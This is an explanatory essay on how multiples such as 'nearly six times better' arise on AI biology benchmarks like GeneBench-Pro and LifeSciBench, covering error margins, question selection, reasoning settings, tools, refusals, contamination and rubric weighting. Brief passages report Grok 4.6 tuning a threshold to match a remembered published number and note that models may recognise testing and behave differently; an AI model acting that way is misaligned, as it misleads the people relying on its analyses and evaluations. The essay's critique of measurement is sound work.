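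Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, which gives narrower margins of error than single attempts. Ten times as many attempts would have made the margins about a third as wide if each had been at a new problem. But a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, so repeated attempts add less information than attempts at new problems would. Sol's margin is 6.3 percentage points on either side, compared with about 7.8 if it had attempted each problem only once.

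Li and Ho calculated their margins with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 129 problems at random from the set, with some problems appearing more than once and others not at all. It then draws attempts at random within each problem and recalculates the average. After 20,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval, which is 2.7% to 7.4% for GPT-5.2 and 22.5% to 35.1% for Sol. Combining the two intervals on a logarithmic scale, as if they were independent, gives a range of roughly 3.5 to 10 for the multiple.

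The errors in the two scores aren't independent, because both models took the same problems. If the set contains unusually hard problems, both scores fall, and the ratio changes less than either of them. A *paired comparison* uses this by computing both averages, and their ratio, on the same random draw of problems. It requires each model's result on each problem. Li and Ho give intervals only for the separate models, so an outsider has to guess how strongly the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio's interval would narrow to about 4 to 9.

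These intervals describe how the multiple might change with another 129 problems of the same kind. For these particular 129, the only remaining uncertainty is luck from one attempt to the next, and the interval narrows to 4.5 to 7.6 at the widest. Neither calculation allows for mistakes in the official answers or for the possibility that the problems are unlike those in a real laboratory.

Sol is clearly the better model on this test, since the intervals for the two pass rates are far apart. "Several times as many" is a safe description of its lead. "Nearly six times" is the best single estimate, but it sounds more exact than it is.

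### How selecting hard questions inflates a multiple

Keeping only the questions that current models get wrong can leave a test with many wrong answers in its answer key, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. It can also produce a very large multiple even when the new model is no better than the old ones.

Suppose a team drafts 400 questions and an old model has a 30% chance of solving each. The team runs the model once and discards the 120 questions it solves. On the 280 that remain, the old model has a recorded score of zero. A new model of the same ability would solve 30% of them, or about 84, and its developer could announce that it solves dozens of problems its predecessor failed to solve. The old model would also solve about 84 if the team ran it again, because it had failed those questions only by chance.

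In practice, questions differ in difficulty, so the filter also makes the test somewhat harder, as the team intended. Suppose the old model had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and no chance in the other half. The team would keep about 80 of the easier questions and all 200 of the impossible ones. On a second run, the old model would score about 17%, which is lower than its original 30% but well above the recorded zero.

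The remedy is to rerun the old model on the final set of questions. Li and Ho appear to have done this, since they report about ten attempts by each GPT model on the finished problems, and five by each Pro version. GPT-5.2's 4.9% therefore doesn't just reflect the problems it happened to fail during drafting.

A subtler bias can remain after a fresh run. OpenAI says its staff used frontier GPT models to evaluate the problems and make them harder. If developers keep revising a problem until a particular model fails, the problem will tend to target that model's weaknesses, and a model that is equally able overall but has different weaknesses would do better. OpenAI suspected that this might have biased the test against GPT models, but it reports that competitors' models at best matched the corresponding GPT model at the time of release, and usually fell well short.

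That reply is about rival companies, whereas the sixfold claim compares two GPT models. OpenAI doesn't name the models it used for the trial runs. If it mostly used GPT-5.2 or something similar, the problems may be especially hard for GPT-5.2, and the multiple would be too high. If it used Sol, the bias could go the other way.

Results on the original GeneBench provide some indirect evidence. It had 103 problems. To make GeneBench-Pro, Li and Ho dropped three of them, substantially redesigned 54, and added 29.

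| Model | GeneBench (April 2026) | GeneBench-Pro (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 3.1% |

All three GPT models scored roughly half as high on the harder set, so the multiples between them barely changed. GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 times as high as GPT-5.2 on the old set and 2.4 times as high on the new one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost three-quarters of its score. If the revisions had targeted GPT-5.2 in particular, it should have lost more than its successors, but it didn't. This makes a large bias against GPT-5.2 less likely, although the comparison is imperfect because Li and Ho also changed the software available to the models, and Sol wasn't in the April tests.

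Choosing hard questions from a finished set can have a similar effect. Li and Ho gave 50 of their problems, favouring relatively difficult ones, to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Sol scores 1.8 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set, but 3.4 times as high on those 50 problems (16.3% against 4.8%). Its multiple over GPT-5.2, however, is 5.1 on the 50 problems, slightly smaller than on the full set. With so few problems, some of these differences are probably due to chance, but an independent tester could honestly report a multiple over Opus 4.8 almost twice as large as the one OpenAI's own figures imply.

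### Numbers from different tests

OpenAI's announcement also mentions that GPT-5, its best model when work on the original GeneBench began, scored "below 5%". Li and Ho give the exact figure as 3.5%, but it comes from the original GeneBench, and they didn't run GPT-5 on GeneBench-Pro. Sol's 28.7% is a GeneBench-Pro score, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that Sol is more than five times as good as GPT-5.

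Dividing 28.7% by 3.5% gives 8.2, but the two scores come from tests of different difficulty. If the harder problems had halved GPT-5's score, as they did for its successors, the multiple would be about 16. That is a guess based on a very small denominator, and only running GPT-5 on GeneBench-Pro would give the actual multiple.

A model's score can also differ between reports that name the same benchmark. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Sol's score on GeneBench-Pro as 32.3%, up from 28.7% in June. The problems or the model version may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance, since 32.3% lies within June's margin of error. Astra scored 37.1% in the September table, which is 1.15 times Sol's September score and 1.3 times its June score. Using the June score therefore doubles the apparent improvement, from 15% to about 30%.

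### Ability scales

Some researchers avoid these problems by placing models on a common scale of ability. The usual method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. It assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest version, the odds of success are e^(ability − difficulty). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has even odds of solving it, and a model one unit higher has odds of about 2.7 to 1. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

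If all GeneBench-Pro problems were equally difficult, the 7.8-fold rise in odds would put Sol about 2.1 units above GPT-5.2. On an easier test where GPT-5.2 scored 50%, the same gap would give Sol 89%, a multiple of 1.8. If GPT-5.2 scored 90%, Sol would score almost 99%, a multiple of 1.1. The problems actually vary a lot in difficulty, so a proper analysis would give a somewhat different gap, but the same improvement in ability can still produce very different multiples.

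The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests.

Such an index can show the difference between two models' abilities, but not how many times better one is. Its predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions. If two models score 120 and 150, the second looks 25% better. With 1,000 added, they score 1,120 and 1,150, and the second looks less than 3% better, although neither model has changed. In the same way, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the temperature at which water freezes.

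The gap is 30 points in both cases, so it makes sense to say that one model's lead is twice as large as another's, or that scores rose faster this year than last year. But a 25% higher index score does not mean that a model is "25% more capable".

### The case for multiples

Multiples are still useful for comparing output. If all the tasks are worth the same and failed attempts do no harm, a model that solves six times as many tasks produces six times the output. A laboratory with 1,000 analyses to do is better off with 287 correct ones than with 49, even if the difference in ability looks modest on some other scale.

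Li and Ho calculated that models were 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than an expert on the original GeneBench, even after allowing for failed attempts. But their calculation leaves out the cost of checking, and a real study has no official answer to check against.

Suppose that an expert needs 20 hours for each analysis, the lower end of the range that OpenAI's reviewers gave, and that checking a model's answer takes two hours. On 100 problems, GPT-5.2 would save 98 hours of analysis but require 200 hours of checking, a net loss of 102 hours. Sol would save 574 hours for the same amount of checking, a net gain of 374 hours. A multiple can't express this change from a net loss to a net gain.

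If checking took only ten minutes, both models would save time, about 81 and 557 hours net. The second figure is 6.9 times the first, fairly close to the ratio of the pass rates. If checking took six hours, neither model would save any time. "Six times as many" is therefore a reasonable guide to output when checking is quick, as it often is for code with automatic tests, but a poor one when the only way to check an analysis is to repeat most of it.

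The assumption that all tasks are worth the same can also be wrong. Sol failed every attempt at 59 of the 129 problems. A laboratory whose most valuable analyses resemble those 59 would gain little from the new model, no matter how many times it ran the model.

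## Checking the conditions of the test

Changing a model's settings, its tools, or the test's rules about refusals and repeated attempts can raise or lower its score even if its knowledge of biology stays the same. In one of the studies below, giving an old model a better tool improved its score slightly more than replacing it with a much newer model did.

### Reasoning effort

OpenAI's "nearly six times" figure compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.2, each at its highest reported reasoning effort. Li and Ho also ran both models at lower settings, where the multiple is usually larger.

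| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 3.7% | 7.4 |
| Low | 1.1% | 14.4% | 13.1 |
| Medium | 2.4% | 22.5% | 9.4 |
| High | 3.5% | 24.4% | 7.0 |
| Extra high | 4.9% | 26.8% | 5.5 |
| Maximum | not reported | 28.7% | – |

The ratio of 13 in this table isn't very precise, because GPT-5.2's 1.1% represents only about 14 passes in nearly 1,300 attempts. Comparing the models at different reasoning settings distorts the result far more. Sol at maximum effort passes 57 times as often as GPT-5.2 with no reasoning, but Sol with no reasoning passes less often than GPT-5.2 at its best setting.

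Even settings with the same name may not be equal. At maximum effort, Sol used about 33,000 tokens per attempt, while Luna, a smaller model in the same family, used 118,000. Token counts are therefore worth checking, although they are an imperfect guide because a larger model does more computing per token. At low effort, Sol used about 5,600 tokens per attempt and passed nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2 did with 52,000, so its lead over GPT-5.2 doesn't come from writing more.

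Li and Ho had no comparable token counts for other companies' models, which makes comparisons with those models harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 4.3% of the time at medium effort and 16.0% at maximum. Sol's pass rate is 5.2 times that of Opus when both are set to medium effort and 1.8 times when both are set to maximum.

More reasoning doesn't always help. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* compares xAI's Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 on LatchBio's own biology benchmarks. Grok 4.6 wrote five to eight times as much reasoning and did better on several benchmarks, but it did worse on SpatialBench, which involves data on where in a tissue genes are active. On one task, Grok 4.6 calculated a defensible answer of 800, declared the task finished, reopened it several times and finally answered 100. Because these are two different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the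 extra reasoning. Measuring that effect requires varying the reasoning setting on a single model, as Li and Ho did.

### Tools and harness

*Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could retrieve the right records from NCBI Virus, a public collection of virus sequences. The test used 120 queries with criteria such as host, place and date of collection, and each agent ran every query three times. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the number of sequences a person had found through the collection's website.

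Luebbert, a member of the team, gives the example of a query about the 2014 Ebola outbreak that should have returned 266 sequences. Given the same prompt three times, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 sequences, then 15, then 5. The team ran a standard analysis on each set to estimate when the outbreak began. The sequences collected by hand gave an estimate of January 2014, while one of Sonnet 4's sets gave 1922.

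The team then built gget virus, a program that translates such criteria into database requests and filters the results the same way every time. All six agents reached at least 90% when they used it.

| Agent | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (a research agent running on Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
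| GPT-5.2 Pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.5 was 5.4 times as accurate as Sonnet 4 when neither model had the tool, but only 1.07 times as accurate when both did. A company that tested its new model with the tool and its old one without it could announce a nearly sixfold improvement, even though the old model would have been almost as accurate with the tool.

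The tool gave Sonnet 4 no new knowledge of virology. According to Luebbert, the agents often understood a query well enough to attempt it but had no reliable way to carry it out. Some, for example, stopped partway through a long download. Working with an awkward database is a useful skill, and GPT-5.5 is clearly better at it, but someone who reads "5.4 times better at virology" will probably think the claim is about knowledge of virology.

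The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because the same team made the test and the tool, and designed the tool to imitate the website that supplied the correct answers. The test also checks only the number of sequences, so an agent could in principle pass with the wrong sequences.

Changing the harness without adding a specialised tool may matter much less. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* compares 508 pairs of runs by Claude Opus 5. In each pair, one run used Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and the other used a harness called Pi. The two runs had the same outcome in 87% of pairs, and the rest split about evenly between the harnesses. The model wrote roughly three times as much reasoning under Claude Code, but the extra reasoning made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. On one task, additional checks kept the model from counting too many subtypes of a cell.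 On another, it calculated the correct figure of about 19%, then rejected it and reported 85%.

The cost differed far more, with Opus 5 costing about a quarter as much under Pi. A company could therefore claim a fourfold saving without changing the model.

Time limits are also part of the harness. LatchBio gave models the same maximum time as its human experts, and Opus 5 sometimes ran out, in a few cases because it was waiting for a background job that never returned. Opus 5 scored 25.0% on long tasks in spatial biology, or 27.8% if the runs with no answer are left out. Sol scored 38.9%, so the time limit doesn't explain Sol's lead.

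Before accepting a claim that one model is several times better than another, a reader should check that both had the same software, databases, internet access and time. Li and Ho's models worked offline with a fixed set of programs. In BioMysteryBench, Anthropic lets its models install software and consult public databases. Either setup is defensible if it applies to both models.

### Repeated attempts

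Suppose that two models each attempt the same four questions four times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct |
| Question 2 | 4 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct |
| Question 3 | 0 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct |
| Question 4 | 0 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Questions solved at least once | 50% | 100% |
| Questions solved every time | 50% | 0% |

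The models are equally good on average, but Model B is twice as good if one success in four attempts is enough, and useless if the answer has to be right every time.

The share of questions solved at least once also grows with the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. In Li and Ho's results, Sol's Pro version had a higher average than the standard version (31.5% against 28.7%) but solved fewer problems at least once (57 against 70), probably because it had five attempts at each problem and the standard version had ten.

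On BioMysteryBench, consistency depends on the difficulty of the questions. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview analyse the results of five attempts per question, and its staff judged the analysis sound. Among questions that a human specialist had solved, Opus 4.6 solved 86% of those it solved at least once in at least four of the five attempts. Among questions that no specialist had solved, it did so for 44% of those it solved at least once, and solved another 44% only once or twice.

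Those last two percentages are less precise than they sound. Together with the model's average score on the hard questions, they imply that the model solved nine of those questions at least once: four reliably, four once or twice, and one three times. The drop in reliability makes sense, and Sonnet 4.6 shows it too, but different results on only one or two questions would change the percentages a lot.

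Users can run a model several times and distrust answers that vary, but this won't catch mistakes the model makes consistently. In the virus study, GPT-5.5 without the tool gave almost identical counts each time it repeated a query, yet about 9% of its answers were wrong.

### Refusals and substitute answers

Developers train their models to refuse hazardous biology questions, and may add filters that block some requests. Each refusal counts as a wrong answer unless the test's makers handle refusals separately.

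Suppose a new model could solve 60 of 100 questions but refuses 20 of them, some easy and some hard. It will score about 48. If an older model refuses nothing and scores 30, the multiple is 1.6 instead of 2. A service might also pass the refused questions to another model. If it passed them to the older one, which would solve about six, the total would be about 54, which doesn't measure either model alone.

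Li and Ho don't say whether any model refused a GeneBench-Pro problem. They excluded attempts that ended in technical errors, including answers in the wrong format, so they may have dropped some refusals instead of counting them as failures. They can't have dropped any for Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, because all five of its attempts at every problem count towards its score. If Opus 4.8 refused any of the problems, part of Sol's lead over it would reflect Anthropic's safeguards. There's no evidence that it did, and most of the problems look harmless, but a count of refusals would show for certain.

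Safeguards can also affect which models appear in a comparison. Nasri and colleagues write that biosafety restrictions on newer models made Sonnet 4 the latest public Claude model they could use, though they also report results for Opus 4.7. A reader who saw only the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4 might conclude that Anthropic was far behind, but Opus 4.7 scored 83.2% without the tool.

Which version of a model to test depends on the question. A biologist deciding whether to pay for a model needs the score of the public version, with its refusals. Researchers need a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, or what someone who got around the safeguards could obtain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends testing both. It also warns that the version without safeguards doesn't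 always score higher. OpenAI's o1 did better on two such tests with safeguards than without, possibly because the training that removes refusals can damage other abilities.

A multiple that compares an unfiltered new model with the public version of an old one answers neither question.

### Contamination

A model whose training data included a test's questions or answers can score well through memorization. This contamination can by itself make a newer model appear several times better than an older one, because newer models usually train on more recent data, which is more likely to include a test that is already public.

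A model can substitute a remembered result for an analysis of the data, even if it has never seen the test itself. LatchBio describes a run in which Grok 4.6 had to count a certain class of genes. The model remembered a figure from a published paper and adjusted its threshold until the analysis produced that number, 553, though it eventually submitted a different answer.

When a test uses published data, it is hard to separate a model's broad knowledge of the field from its memory of the answer. Anthropic attributes some of Opus 4.6's successes on the hardest BioMysteryBench questions to its knowledge of hundreds of thousands of papers. A well-read biologist has the same kind of advantage, but if one of those papers describes the dataset in the question, the model may be recalling the answer.

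Unpublished laboratory records avoid most of this problem. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs that is easily confused with FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, contains 20 tasks built from such records in drug discovery and genomics. The model gets everything the laboratory knew at a certain moment, but not how the laboratory interpreted it or what it decided. The model must then commit to a next step, and markers check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

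OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The 95% intervals, 34% to 48% and 33% to 49%, overlap almost completely, so the test doesn't show which model is better. Each model attempted each task only once and used its own company's harness, so even a clear difference in scores might not have come from the models. The difference in median time, five minutes for Astra and 35 for Opus 5.5, might not have come from the models either.

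Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Models score points for matching the laboratory's decisions, and laboratories sometimes make bad ones. Gamow Labs offers to produce similar tasks for partners, so it has a commercial reason to show that current models need them. Training a model on such tasks might raise its LabBench score without improving its judgement elsewhere as much.

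Li and Ho simulated their data, so no earlier paper could contain the answers. They have published ten of the 129 problems so that readers can check later models for contamination. Sol scored 24.0% on those ten and 28.7% on the full set. If a later model does far better on the public problems than on the others, its training data probably included them, but the difference would have to be very large because the margin of error on ten problems is about 23 percentage points.

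### Wording and answer format

Instructions can also change a score. Reilly and colleagues chose five tasks in which every model had got a key decision wrong, and added one sentence to each. The sentence pointed to evidence that Astra already had, without giving the answer. In a task about a drug's effects, the added sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra then got all five decisions right, and its average score on these tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

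Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems plausible, but whoever wrote the hints knew the answers, and a scientist with a real problem has nobody to tell her which evidence matters. Astra also had only one attempt at each task with the hint. It had failed these tasks before, so it might have done somewhat better on a second attempt even without the hint, although luck alone is unlikely to reverse all five decisions.

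A developer could produce a twofold gain by spending weeks improving the prompt for its new model and reusing an old score for the previous one. Readers should therefore look for the prompts, or at least a statement that both models received the same ones.

The answer format can determine whether a test shows any gain at all. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two results from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct option, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44%, about 1.3 times o1's 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

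### Who ran the test

OpenAI wrote GeneBench-Pro, ran every model on it and published the sixfold claim. The claim may still be true, but a developer knows its own models best and has little incentive to get the best results from a competitor's. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have compared their new models with outdated scores from competitors.

OpenAI announced in June that Artificial Analysis would test models independently on the 50-problem subset, but Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have published any results as of early October 2026. The available scores on those problems come from OpenAI.

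If Artificial Analysis publishes a score for Sol, it should be close to OpenAI's. Both would have used the same 50 problems, so any chance difference would come mainly from variation between attempts. With ten attempts per problem on each side, the two scores would rarely differ by more than about five percentage points by chance. A larger gap would suggest that the two organisations had used different settings, harnesses, safeguards or versions of the model. Close agreement would show that OpenAI had run the test fairly, but not that its answer key was right.

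Results from a different test are weaker confirmation. On LatchBio's long tasks in spatial biology, Sol scored 3.5 times as high as Opus 4.8 (38.9% against 11.1%). This supports OpenAI's finding that Sol is the stronger model, but it is little help in judging whether the 1.8-fold lead on GeneBench-Pro is accurate.

Whoever runs a test, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

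### What a report should disclose

Readers can make these checks only if developers publish the details. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, refined with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and non-profit organisations. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test was built and marked, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the baselines and the interpretation of the results.

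Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. None of the reports fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none included an example question. On the virology test, only Google gave margins of error and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts, though all three companies could have published both.

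STREAM is meant for tests of dangerous abilities, so not all of it applies to GeneBench-Pro, but the parts about test conditions do. The table applies those parts and a few related criteria to Li and Ho's paper.

| What STREAM asks for | What the GeneBench-Pro paper discloses |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks and an example | Yes: 129 problems, ten of them public in full |
| Exact version of each model, and whether it matches the released one | Partly: names and reasoning settings only |
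| Safeguards in place, and their effect on the results | No |
| Prompts, tools and resource limits | Mostly: instructions, software and lack of internet access, but no token limit |
| Average results, margins of error and number of attempts | Yes, for all 60 combinations of model and setting |
| Results under other conditions | Partly: several reasoning settings, but only one harness |
| Human baseline, or a reason for not having one | Partly: an estimate of the hours an expert would need, but no expert scores |

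This is better than many developers manage. It establishes that GPT-5.2 and Sol worked in the same environment with the same number of attempts, which rules out several of the simplest ways to inflate a multiple. OpenAI may have published some of the missing details elsewhere, but McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in a single document, so that readers don't have to piece the evidence together.

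Outsiders could more easily work out why Sol's score rose between June and September if both the model and the problems had exact version labels.

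## Taking the domain score apart

A domain score combines results on quite different tasks, and the benchmark's makers decide how to combine them. Even when two models work under identical conditions, the same results can produce several multiples, depending on that choice.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of literature and design tasks. An old model passes 80% of the literature tasks and 10% of the design tasks, while a new one passes 80% of the literature tasks and 40% of the design tasks.

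| Summary | Old model | New model | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two pass rates | 45% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Geometric mean (square root of their product) | 28% | 57% | 2 |
| Average of the two multiples (1 and 4) | – | – | 2.5 |
| Design tasks alone | 10% | 40% | 4 |

Using the *ratio of averages*, 1.33, means assuming that an extra success is worth the same in literature and design tasks, and that the user's work is split evenly between them. Someone with 50 tasks of each kind would get 45 successes from the old model and 60 from the new one. Most benchmarks combine their tasks this way.

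The *geometric mean* weights equal proportional gains equally, so going from 10% to 20% on design counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on literature. This makes sense when a project needs both skills. If a model has to find the right papers and then design an experiment from them, and the two steps succeed independently, these gains raise the share of projects it completes from 4% to 16%. That is a fourfold gain over two steps, or twofold per step. However, the lowest scores, which are often the least certain, have a large effect, and a single zero reduces the whole score to zero.

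The *average of the multiples*, 2.5, could describe the average gain at two laboratories, one doing only literature work and the other only design, if each compares its output with what it had before. But it is hard to defend as a general measure, because the result depends on which model is in the denominator. The old model does 100% as well as the new one on literature and 25% as well on design, an average of 62.5%, which would make the new model only 1.6 times as good. If one model scores 80% on literature and 10% on design, and another scores 10% and 80%, this method makes each about four times as good as the other.

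The *design ratio*, 4, is the right figure for someone who only wants designs, provided the claim mentions design. If the new model had improved by the same factor on both kinds of task, all four multiples would be equal, so a large difference between them is a sign that the gain is uneven.

### Choosing tasks means choosing weights

The ratio of averages depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. With 90 literature tasks and 10 design tasks, the scores would be 73% and 76%, a multiple of 1.04. With 10 literature tasks and 90 design tasks, they would be 17% and 44%, a multiple of 2.6.

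OpenAI's FrontierScience tests models on physics, chemistry and biology. Its main set has 100 short questions in the style of science olympiads and 60 research tasks. Mint's *OpenAI introduces FrontierScience to test AI’s expert-level scientific reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Its overall score would be 57.5% if every question and task counted equally and 51% if the two parts did, but a scientist couldn't learn much from either figure about how the model does on research.

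*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, has a much more detailed structure. It describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The team asked practising scientists which kinds of work they did most often and grouped the replies into seven workflows. (OpenAI's earlier list of six combined translation and communication.) The team also sorted the tasks into seven domains, including genomics, medicinal chemistry, screening and clinical science. These domains suit drug companies but leave out ecology and plant science, so "life sciences" here mostly means the science behind new medicines.

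Each task has equal weight in the overall score, so each workflow counts in proportion to its number of tasks. Scientific communication has nine tasks, or 1.2% of the total. If the seven workflows had equal weight, scientific communication would count for 14%, about 12 times as much.

The multiple also depends on how many easy tasks the benchmark includes. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, passes 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passes 25.7%, a multiple of 1.40. Adding 250 tasks that both models always solved would reduce the multiple to 1.18. Adding 250 tasks that neither could solve would lower both pass rates but leave the multiple unchanged.

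### Weights inside a task

LifeSciBench's rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task, each worth a certain number of points. These points are also weights and can have odd effects.

One task asks whether experiments on mice with transplanted human brain immune cells provide enough evidence to support a new antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The correct verdict is that they don't, which earns 5 of the 72 points (7%) even if the reasons given are vague. The other 67 points are for specific weaknesses in the evidence, so an answer that listed them all but left out the verdict would earn 93%. The rubric's author evidently cared more about the reasoning, which is reasonable, but a manager who needed a decision might care more about the verdict.

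In another task, the model reviews a study whose main conclusion is that a liver disease makes the liver age faster. The rubric awards 18 points for finding faults in that conclusion, 24 for faults in quality control and the correction of differences between batches, and 26 for faults in the handling of duplicate measurements. An answer needs 70% of the 68 points to pass. If it covers the first two groups fully but misses the third, it earns 62% and fails. If it misses every fault in the main conclusion but covers the other two groups fully, it earns 74% and passes.

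### Partial credit and pass marks

Liu and colleagues report both the average share of rubric points and the share of answers that reach the 70% pass mark. They don't explain why they chose 70%, though OpenAI had used the same mark for the research tasks in FrontierScience. By contrast, Koch and colleagues based the pass mark for BixBench3 on specialists' ratings of actual results.

A pass mark can greatly exaggerate a small improvement or hide a large one. If a model goes from 65% to 72% on every task, its average credit rises by about a tenth, but its pass rate goes from 0% to 100%. If a model goes from 20% to 65% on every task, its average credit more than triples, but its pass rate stays at zero.

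The published results are less extreme, but GPT-Rosalind's lead over every other model still looks larger in pass rates than in average credit.

| Model | Average credit | Pass rate | GPT-Rosalind's multiple (credit) | GPT-Rosalind's multiple (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% | 1.12 | 1.53 |
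| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% | 1.44 | 2.78 |

OpenAI could truthfully have described GPT-Rosalind as nearly three times as good as Grok 4.3, or as 44% better.

GPT-Rosalind also has many near misses. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the credit but passed less than 20% of the time. If a slightly better model scored just over the pass mark on all of them, its pass rate would be 12 to 15 percentage points higher than GPT-Rosalind's, but its average credit would be at most about three points higher.

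Average credit is the better measure for a scientist who will finish the work herself, because a partly correct answer may save her time. A pass rate is better for someone who needs a nearly complete answer. But neither measure shows how often an answer is safe to use without checking, since even a passing answer can miss 30% of the points.

### LifeSciBench by workflow

OpenAI publishes pass rates for several workflows, and for tasks with and without supporting material such as data files, figures or web links.

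| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 25.7% | 36.1% | 1.40 |
| Translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients) | 36.8% | 57.7% | 1.57 |
| Scientific communication (nine tasks) | 56.3% | 71.1% | 1.26 |
| Design, optimization and prediction | – | 30.7% | – |
| Analysis | – | 30.3% | – |
| Text only | 29.9% | 45.1% | 1.51 |
| With files or links | 21.9% | 28.1% | 1.28 |

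Communication has the highest pass rate, but readers can learn very little from it because it has only nine tasks. Its gain of 14.8 percentage points amounts to about 1.3 tasks and accounts for only 0.2 points of the overall 10.4-point gain. OpenAI also advises caution about this category.

GPT-Rosalind passes nearly 58% of the translation tasks but only about 30% of the tasks in design and in analysis. Liu and colleagues found that design and analysis together make up 61% of the tasks that even the best model passes less than a fifth of the time. GPT-Rosalind's advantage is also smaller on tasks with files or links, which make up about half the benchmark and probably more than half of many scientists' work.

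GPT-Rosalind ranks first among five models, three from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. As Buntz points out, the comparison leaves out Anthropic's Claude models. This gap matters because Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on GeneBench-Pro. In July, OpenAI said it had left the newer Claude Fable 5 out of its GeneBench-Pro results because Fable 5 refused most of the questions. Refusals might also be a problem on LifeSciBench, but Opus 4.8's GeneBench-Pro score shows that they need not rule out every Claude model.

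Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences research, told Buntz that outside experts designed the rubrics but that GPT-5.5 marks the answers. GPT-5.5 therefore marked its own answers and those of other OpenAI models. If it gives higher marks to answers written in its own style, the scores could exaggerate the OpenAI models' lead over Gemini and Grok, though this wouldn't readily explain why GPT-Rosalind beats GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues say independent experts marked a sample of the same answers as a check, but they don't report how closely the marks agreed.

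### MedChemBench

OpenAI released MedChemBench, a medicinal chemistry benchmark, in November 2026. Medicinal chemists design and test series of related molecules in search of a drug, and a change that improves one property often makes another worse. The benchmark has 99 problems drawn from 117 papers and patents, and includes 761 different molecular structures. In most problems, the model receives what the researchers knew at one point in a project, including their aims, the compounds they had studied and some of the results.

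OpenAI awards credit for four components:

- *Molecular structures*: assembling a molecule correctly from drawings and chemical groups.
- *Scientific reasoning*: explaining a finding or a choice with the evidence supplied.
- *Ranking and selection*: choosing or ordering compounds according to stated requirements.
- *Property predictions*: estimating values and categories reported in the source, with partial credit for numbers that come close.

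One problem concerns compounds that block PRMT5, a protein cancer researchers study as a drug target. The model has to predict how strongly three related compounds block the protein in cells, how easily they cross a barrier of cells and how fast liver enzymes break them down. Later experiments, which OpenAI withheld from the model, showed a trade-off in which one compound blocked the protein at a lower concentration, while another crossed the barrier more easily and lasted longer. The model also earns credit for reproducing measurements already in the prompt, which is much easier than predicting new ones.

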